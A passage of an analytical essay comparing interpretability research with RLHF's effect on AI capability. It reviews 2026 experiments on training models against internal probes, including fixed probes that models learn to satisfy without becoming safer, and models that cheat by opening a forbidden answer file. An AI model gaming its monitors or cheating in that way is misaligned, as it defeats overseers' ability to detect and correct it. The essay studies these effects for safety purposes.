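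Nanda disagrees with the objection more fundamentally. He argues that all training pushes a model towards some imperfect proxy for what developers want, and he sees no principle that makes this acceptable for behaviour but forbidden for internals. Interpretability also includes many different tools, so training that defeats a linear probe may not defeat a non-linear one, and training on one concept may leave others readable. He expects the purpose of the training to matter too. Using internals to stop a model from cluttering its code seems fairly harmless to him, but using them to penalize reward hacking might make deception in general harder to detect. Above all, he thinks these are empirical questions, and that forbidding the research would leave them unanswered.

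The critic who wanted a held-out detector replied that companies don't wait for the answers. In his account, Anthropic originally trained on its models' written reasoning without first showing that this was safe, and OpenAI had to write a whole paper to show that such training can teach models to hide their intentions. He expects the same to happen with models' internals. If a method seems to fix reward hacking, companies will use it by default unless someone has already proved that it does harm, which he considers a completely unreasonable burden of proof. Nanda answered that the proof would be easy to get, and that he would probably assign it to a junior researcher. He added that critics would also have to show that the damaged tool had been worth keeping, which was easier for written reasoning because it was plainly useful for monitoring.

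Nanda is right that the facts were missing in February 2026. But his critic was talking about what companies do without them, and RLHF's history supports the critic on this.

### What later experiments found

Two sets of results from later in 2026 answer some of Nanda's questions, though only for small models. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, used gradients through the probe, the most direct method. It compared fixed probes with probes that the researchers kept updating as the model changed.

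The fixed probes failed as critics had predicted. The models soon satisfied them completely, but their score for harmful answers stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is consistent with Goodfire's result, because Goodfire's fixed probe read a frozen copy of the network, while training could change the network that these probes read. When the probes were continually updated, harmful answers fell substantially. Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model, also scored higher for honesty on a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Its score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

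Nanda had guessed that regularly updating the probe would be the most dangerous variant, because it pushes the model away from being readable by any probe. In this experiment, a newly fitted linear probe still worked about as well after training as before. Its AUC was 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty and 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness. This is evidence against his guess but doesn't settle it, because a longer or harder training run would apply more pressure, and the researchers tested the new probes mainly on the kind of data they had used in training.

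The improvement in harmful answers was also odd in ways the scores don't show. The trained models almost never refused outright. One answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and others often produced broken text. The probe's signal covered what to avoid but not what a good answer looks like. Such a model is safer, but it would be a worse product than one that politely declines. The honesty result was cleaner, with coherent answers that challenged false premises, and would be welcome in a product too.

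Goodfire's follow-up, announced in November 2026, addressed cheating. As Booth describes it, models had to solve number puzzles with access to a file of answers that they were told not to open. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught them to open it almost every time, and adding a penalty based on a probe for reward hacking reduced this to nearly zero. The effect carried over to chess, where models trained with the penalty looked at the answers less than 1% of the time, compared with 99% for models trained without it. Reducing cheating improves both safety and product quality. The models were about 1/300th the size of frontier systems.

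*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) tested such training on puzzles and chess. When gradients flowed through the probe, the original probe's accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57, where 0.50 is chance. In the other variants it stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. Refitting the probe restored its accuracy to 0.97 or 0.98 every time. So Nanda was right that gradients matter, but the model still represented the information in a different form. The researchers could refit the probe because they knew which attempts were cheating, and an auditor looking for deception in a frontier model wouldn't have equivalent labels.

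### How hard it would be for a frontier company

Nanda wasn't worried about immediate harm, mainly because frontier companies have highly optimized training systems and he thought bringing model internals into them would be such a "massive pain" that only a large benefit would justify it. A commenter asked why a company couldn't just run a probe on the activations after each answer and add the result to the reward. Nanda conceded that this would be fairly annoying rather than very annoying. The company would still have to apply the probe while the model writes, or run the model over its answers a second time, and he expected resistance to any extra complexity in a process where mistakes are so expensive. Another commenter thought he could make the change in a few days at most, with little risk to anything else, and that even regularly retraining the probe wouldn't be hard.

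The critics seem to have the stronger case for the reward version. Companies already train against scores from reward models, so much of the infrastructure exists. Labels are also cheap. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fitted a reward probe with 500 graded responses, which cost about $2.43 to label. Nanda's estimate is more plausible for deleting directions or passing gradients through a probe, which would require deeper changes.

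Researchers outside Goodfire have started to use interpretability signals as rewards to address ordinary product problems. For example, *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) trains a system to answer questions from retrieved documents, and subtracts a penalty from the reward when a frozen detector finds signs of hallucination in the system's internal features.

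No frontier company appears to have announced that it rewards its models based on their internals. The arrangement between OpenAI and Goodfire comes closest because, according to IT之家, it gives Goodfire's researchers access to internal signals during training. A person still decides whether to change the training in response to a probe, so the optimization pressure on the probe is much weaker than in reinforcement learning, but there is still some. If OpenAI changes a model's training whenever Goodfire's tools detect a problem, and stops when they detect none, it will be selecting for models in which those tools can't detect problems.

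## Where the analogy holds and where it fails

Training a model on readings of its own internals is the use of interpretability that most resembles RLHF, but it is a small part of the field. The fifth premise is the broader claim that interpretability resembles RLHF in the respects that gave RLHF its effect. The table covers the respects that bear on speeding up AI.

| | RLHF in 2022 | Interpretability in 2026 |
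|---|---|---|
| What the research yields | A model that behaves better | Mostly knowledge about a model |
| Steps to revenue | Train the model, release it | Find something, check it, decide what to change, retrain, release |
| Substitutes | Supervised fine-tuning, which was somewhat worse | Prompting, small classifiers and reading the output, which are often as good |
| Adoption | A published recipe that produces an ordinary model | Access to activations, and new probes for each new model |
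| Investment waiting for a trigger | A lot | Much less |

The most important difference is probably in what the research produces. When OpenAI finished training InstructGPT, it had a better product and soon made it the default for its customers. An interpretability study usually produces a claim about a model, for example that a certain direction in its activations is associated with flattery. Before a company can make money from that claim, someone has to check it, decide how much flattery is too much, find the training data responsible, change the data and train again. The project can fail at any of these steps. Steering and training on internals take fewer steps because they change the model directly, and for monitoring, the knowledge is useful by itself.

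Developers can often solve a model's problems without studying its internals. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives the example of the flattering version of GPT-4o. As far as the public knows, nobody used the model's internals to notice the flattery, find its causes or fix it. Potts works on interpretability at Stanford University and calls it one of his favourite research areas, so he had no reason to play down interpretability's role.

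In a more direct test in 2026, Anthropic gave AI agents a transcript of another model's behaviour and asked how likely it was that a particular edit to the prompt would have changed that behaviour. Some agents could also query the other model's activations five times, but they predicted no better than agents with only the transcript. This is one evaluation, and better tools might have helped, but reading a transcript takes very little work.

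RLHF had weaker competition than interpretability does. It clearly beat supervised fine-tuning, whereas steering with sparse autoencoder features did far worse than ordinary prompting in the AxBench comparison. Monitoring is the main case in which interpretability clearly beats its substitutes, and its advantage there is lower cost.

RLHF and interpretability probes differ less in ease of adoption than it might seem. Meta copied RLHF within months, whereas a probe works only on the model whose activations it was trained on, so a company has to train new probes for each new model. This is a small job for a company that trains its own models, but impossible for a customer who pays to use a closed one.

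The last difference is timing. In 2022, language models were better than most investors realised, so one good product could attract a lot of investment. Now the four largest spenders plan capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026. By the simple formula for the effect of ChatGPT, an extra $10 billion would bring AGI forward by about five days, compared with ten days in 2023. But each of those days may matter more, because much more safety work is under way than in 2018, when Christiano thought a lost week did little harm.

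### The rocket analogy

The best-known argument for a close likeness is *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a 2024 LessWrong post. At its peak, the space race took up 4.4% of the US federal budget. According to the post, the government spent this much because landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon requires much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. This overlap let scientists think of themselves as explorers while they built what the military wanted.

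The post suggests that interpretability researchers are in a similar position. A company that can look inside its models may spot inefficiencies and find ways to fix them, so it has a reason to favour this kind of safety research over others. That preference can shape the field without anyone lying, because companies offer salaries and prestige, training programmes prepare people for the jobs on offer, and newcomers imitate those who seem to be doing well. The post therefore advises researchers to ask who will cite their work, rather than whether they can think of a story in which it does good.

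According to a footnote on RLHF, ChatGPT could never have reached 100 million users so quickly if it hadn't been helpful, and getting AI to do what people want is currently the fastest way to grow the industry. On this view, RLHF and interpretability are both safety research that companies support because it is useful to them.

The argument has become stronger since 2024, now that Google and Anthropic use probes in their products and OpenAI has considered buying Goodfire. Interpretability may also have a bottleneck to remove, since some buyers, such as hospitals, hold back because nobody can vouch for what a model will do. If interpretability research gave them that assurance, it could release demand much as RLHF did.

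It could do so even if the assurance were wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the main risks. A customer who trusts a model pays the same whether or not that trust is justified. False assurance that still attracted customers would be the worst outcome for someone worried about both speed and safety, though no interpretability tool currently offers assurance of this kind.

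Several commenters thought the post had the wrong explanation for interpretability's popularity. One pointed out that interpretability offers well-defined projects and quick feedback, whereas most research that might help with superhuman systems offers neither and is miserable to do. He agreed that too many people were choosing problems because they were easy to work on, but saw no need for a commercial motive to explain it. He thought interpretability's uselessness for capability counted against it, if anything, and that company leaders found it far less appealing than RLHF. Someone who had talked to many newcomers agreed that they came for the cleaner projects, which were also easier to explain to other academics.

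Another commenter doubted that commercial promise had greatly increased interpretability's funding. He guessed that the direct commercial case accounts for less than half the funding of company teams working to prevent an AI takeover. Companies also want to please employees and recruits who care about safety, and to reduce the cost of regulation. Apollo's history fits this view better than the post suggests, because a government can spend heavily on prestige without expecting to use the technology. Commenters noted that less than half of Apollo's budget went on launch vehicles, that NASA mostly adapted existing military rockets, and that the main purpose was to impress neutral countries.

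Habryka suggested that companies have a different commercial motive, because interpretability trains people to be ordinary machine learning engineers, companies know how to judge the work, and some of the people they hire for it will later move to capability research. The other commenter found this plausible for Anthropic's junior hires but doubted that anyone at DeepMind thinks that way. If Habryka is right, interpretability could speed up AI through researchers who move to capability work, as RLHF partly did, even if no company used its findings.

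These replies reasonably explain why people fund and choose interpretability, but they barely address its effects. Christiano didn't choose RLHF for its commercial value either, yet it succeeded commercially. The replies are also somewhat out of date, because interpretability had hardly any paying customers in 2024.

### What H3 and Hyena borrowed

People who worry about spillover usually cite H3 and Hyena, two language model designs that drew on a 2022 finding by Anthropic researchers about induction heads. These are parts of a language model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it will come next. If a text has mentioned "Ms Okafor", an induction head helps the model write "Okafor" after the next "Ms". The researchers argued that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt.

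Transformers do this with attention, which compares each token with every earlier one. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A state space model is cheaper on long texts because it carries a running summary forward instead:

x_i = A x_{i−1} + B u_i

y_i = C x_i + D u_i

Here u_i is the current input, x_i the summary, y_i the output, and A, B, C and D are matrices. The summary has a fixed size, so it may no longer contain what the model needs.

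*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) used the work on induction heads to study why state space models were worse than transformers at language. It gave small models two artificial tasks. In one, the model had to recall which token had followed a special marker. In the other, it read pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and had to give the number paired with "a".

| Two-layer model | Token after the marker | Number for a letter |
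|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100% | 100% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs could not remember what came after a particular event or compare tokens across the text. They built H3 to do both. One component shifts recent inputs along a short memory, so that [a, b, c] becomes [0, a, b]. Another stores information for the rest of the text, and multiplying the two components' signals lets the model compare tokens.

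Interpretability thus helped diagnose the weakness. The idea of multiplying signals came from an earlier form of attention that used less compute, and the task with letters and numbers came from a 2016 paper on memory in neural networks. Somebody could have found the same weakness without knowing about induction heads.

On ordinary web text, H3 closed most of the gap with the transformer. The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of words that remain plausible as the next one, so lower is better. The transformer scored 20.6, H3 21.0 and the older designs 24.0 and 24.9. But the best version of H3 kept two layers of attention and scored 19.6. Gated State Spaces, which had failed the tests, scored 19.8 when it also had two attention layers. The part of the design inspired by interpretability therefore made very little difference to the version people would want to use.

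*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) took the idea further with harder versions of the same tests. Hyena could recall items from a sequence of 131,000 tokens with 97% accuracy. It also matched a transformer of 355 million parameters with almost 20% less computation, though a smaller model showed no real reduction. The reduction was in operations rather than time, because Hyena used the chips less efficiently. It became faster than well-optimized attention only once texts reached somewhere between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens.

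*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a LessWrong post about H3, treated H3 as real evidence that understanding models leads to capability advances, but expected neither design to shorten AI timelines much. In the comments, Lawrence Chan replied that capability researchers had credited interpretability for advances before, and that as far as he knew none of those advances had lasted as models grew. He didn't think H3 should change anyone's mind much in either direction. He added that because so few advances last, one that did could have a very large effect.

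At first the designs seemed to be going the same way, when *Zoology* (2023) traced most of their remaining disadvantage to recall, the ability that the tests had targeted. But H3's design became one of the starting points for Mamba, a more successful state space model, and the main models in IBM's Granite 4.0 family of October 2025 consist mostly of Mamba-type layers with a few layers of attention. Evo 2, the DNA model that Goodfire studied, is built on a descendant of Hyena. The designs have therefore had more influence than the early discussion suggested, although no leading chatbot is known to depend on them and interpretability contributed only a little to them in the first place.

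### Later candidates

A critic of the rocket post wrote that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major contribution to capability that would not have happened anyway. Nanda gave a similar assessment in early 2026 but made an exception for catching misuse.

Potts thinks the field deserves more credit. Besides H3, he mentions register tokens, which give image models extra slots for storing intermediate results. He also mentions better ways of telling a model where each word is in a text, which helped make today's long prompts possible. But he counts any careful analysis of how networks behave as interpretability, including the informal kind that engineers do while fixing a problem. By that definition, interpretability contributes to capability all the time, and would continue to do so even if every safety researcher gave it up. His list would be much shorter if it included only research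 by safety-minded people.

A finding about model internals did reach a major developer in 2025. Researchers had noticed that language models direct a surprising amount of attention to the first token of a text, whatever it is. The weights that a part of the model gives to different tokens have to add up to one, so a part that finds nothing relevant must still put its attention somewhere. In gpt-oss, the open models that OpenAI released that August, the weight on token i is

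exp(s_i) / [exp(b) + exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_n)]

where s_i measures how relevant the token seems and b is a number the model learns. If four tokens all score zero and b is 3, the weights add up to only 17%, and this part of the model has nearly switched itself off. OpenAI's documentation compares the feature to the earlier finding. It is a small refinement, and the researchers who made the finding wanted to process long texts cheaply, so this isn't a case of safety research spilling over.

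Recent surveys contain no sign of a breakthrough. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) still treats using interpretability findings to improve reinforcement learning as a future challenge. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) reports that developers increasingly use interpretability to edit and steer models, but that models designed to be interpretable typically do worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks. Barez and colleagues have no heading for capability spillover among the field's risks, which may be because there has been so little of it or because few people are looking. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) does raise the questions of how to reduce the research's downside risks and how interpretability could help evaluators bring out what a model can do. A method for bringing out a model's abilities might also help product teams.

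Influence on how researchers think would be much harder to detect. One commenter compared the work of Chris Olah's team to a good linear algebra textbook, which has surely improved machine learning even though nobody can name a result it led to. The critic replied that companies have little reason to pay for benefits that everyone shares, so this kind of influence wouldn't support the rocket post. He also doubted that the most important intuitions in capability research came from interpretability, though neither he nor the commenter had a way to measure this influence.

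Interpretability's poor record of improving capability is also less reassuring if its record on safety is equally poor. One commenter on the H3 post argued that it was, and that most findings would eventually go to capability because capability work is easier and has more people doing it. Another objected that one more way to make models more capable may hardly matter if there are already many, while a workable approach to a problem that has almost none could matter a lot.

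The difference could be large. In a hypothetical case with ten independent ways to improve capability, each with a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 97%, and an eleventh adds less than one percentage point. If safety has a single approach with a 10% chance, a second one like it adds nine points. The reply is logically correct, but it helps interpretability only if interpretability is a workable approach to safety. Despite his enthusiasm, Potts wrote in 2025 that he still had no success story to point to there.

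### Inferring from one success

People discuss RLHF because it succeeded. Other research with the same motives has had much less commercial effect. In 2016, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published work on how an ideal reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it hasn't yet proved. Researchers at DeepMind and Oxford studied how to train agents that don't learn to resist human interruption. Others developed penalties for agents that change more of the world than their task requires. None of this seems to have led to a product, and neither do debate and iterated amplification, at least as their inventors proposed them. *What just happened?* complains that the "next thing" supposed to follow RLHF more or less never came.

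Two other lines of safety research did reach products: Constitutional AI and Anthropic's classifiers for detecting jailbreaks. Of the eight lines counted here, including RLHF, three reached products and one had a commercial effect large enough to cause this dispute. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate from so few cases. After k successes in n cases, the estimated chance that the next case succeeds is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

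| Cases counted | Large commercial effects | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF alone | 1 of 1 | 67% |
| Lines that reached products | 1 of 3 | 40% |
| All eight lines | 1 of 8 | 20% |

The 67% estimate is worthless, since RLHF is in the sample only because it succeeded. The 20% estimate suits someone starting a new line of safety research with no idea where it will lead, but the list of eight cases behind it isn't systematic, and adding more forgotten projects would lower it further. Interpretability already has products, so the 40% estimate fits it better, though three cases are too few to rely on.

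Some of the apparent failures may also just need more time. RLHF took five years to get from the 2017 paper to ChatGPT, and Ngo thinks scalable oversight could still have a large effect on capability. Facts about interpretability itself, such as who pays for it and what they could use instead, are much better evidence than any of these rates.

### Cheaper monitoring and cheaper training

Suppose a probe detects misuse just as well as the monitor a company already uses, costs less to run, and has no other effect. If the company saved $200 million a year, as in the earlier example, and spent all of it on building more powerful models, the formula for extra investment gives a speedup of less than three hours.

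RLHF's history is relevant to this probe only if the cost of monitoring was keeping a product off the market. If the company would otherwise have paid for the more expensive monitor, the probe has little effect on the race. If it would have released the product with no monitor at all, the probe improves safety with almost no commercial side effect. But if it would have held the product back, the probe has removed a barrier to commercialization, and the worry about RLHF applies in full. The same probe could have any of these effects depending on the company, so we can't predict which from its technical details alone.

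An interpretability finding could reduce the computation needed to train a model by 20%, as Hyena seemed likely to do, and do nothing for safety. If the computation in the largest training runs grows fourfold every year, that saving equals about eight weeks of growth, since ln(1.25)/ln(4) is 0.16 years. Eight weeks is also the low end of Habryka's estimate for ChatGPT. The eight-week figure for the finding assumes that the saving holds for the largest models, which H3 and Hyena give reason to doubt. It also assumes that nobody else would have found an equivalent, which the number of people working on efficiency gives reason to doubt.

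RLHF's history adds little here, because a more efficient training method speeds up AI even if it has no customers. This finding also has no safety benefit to weigh against the speedup. Ann and Ben disagreed about RLHF, but both would count this finding as harmful even if RLHF had never existed. By Ann's estimate it adds 0.16 percentage points of risk, and by Ben's it adds 0.40.
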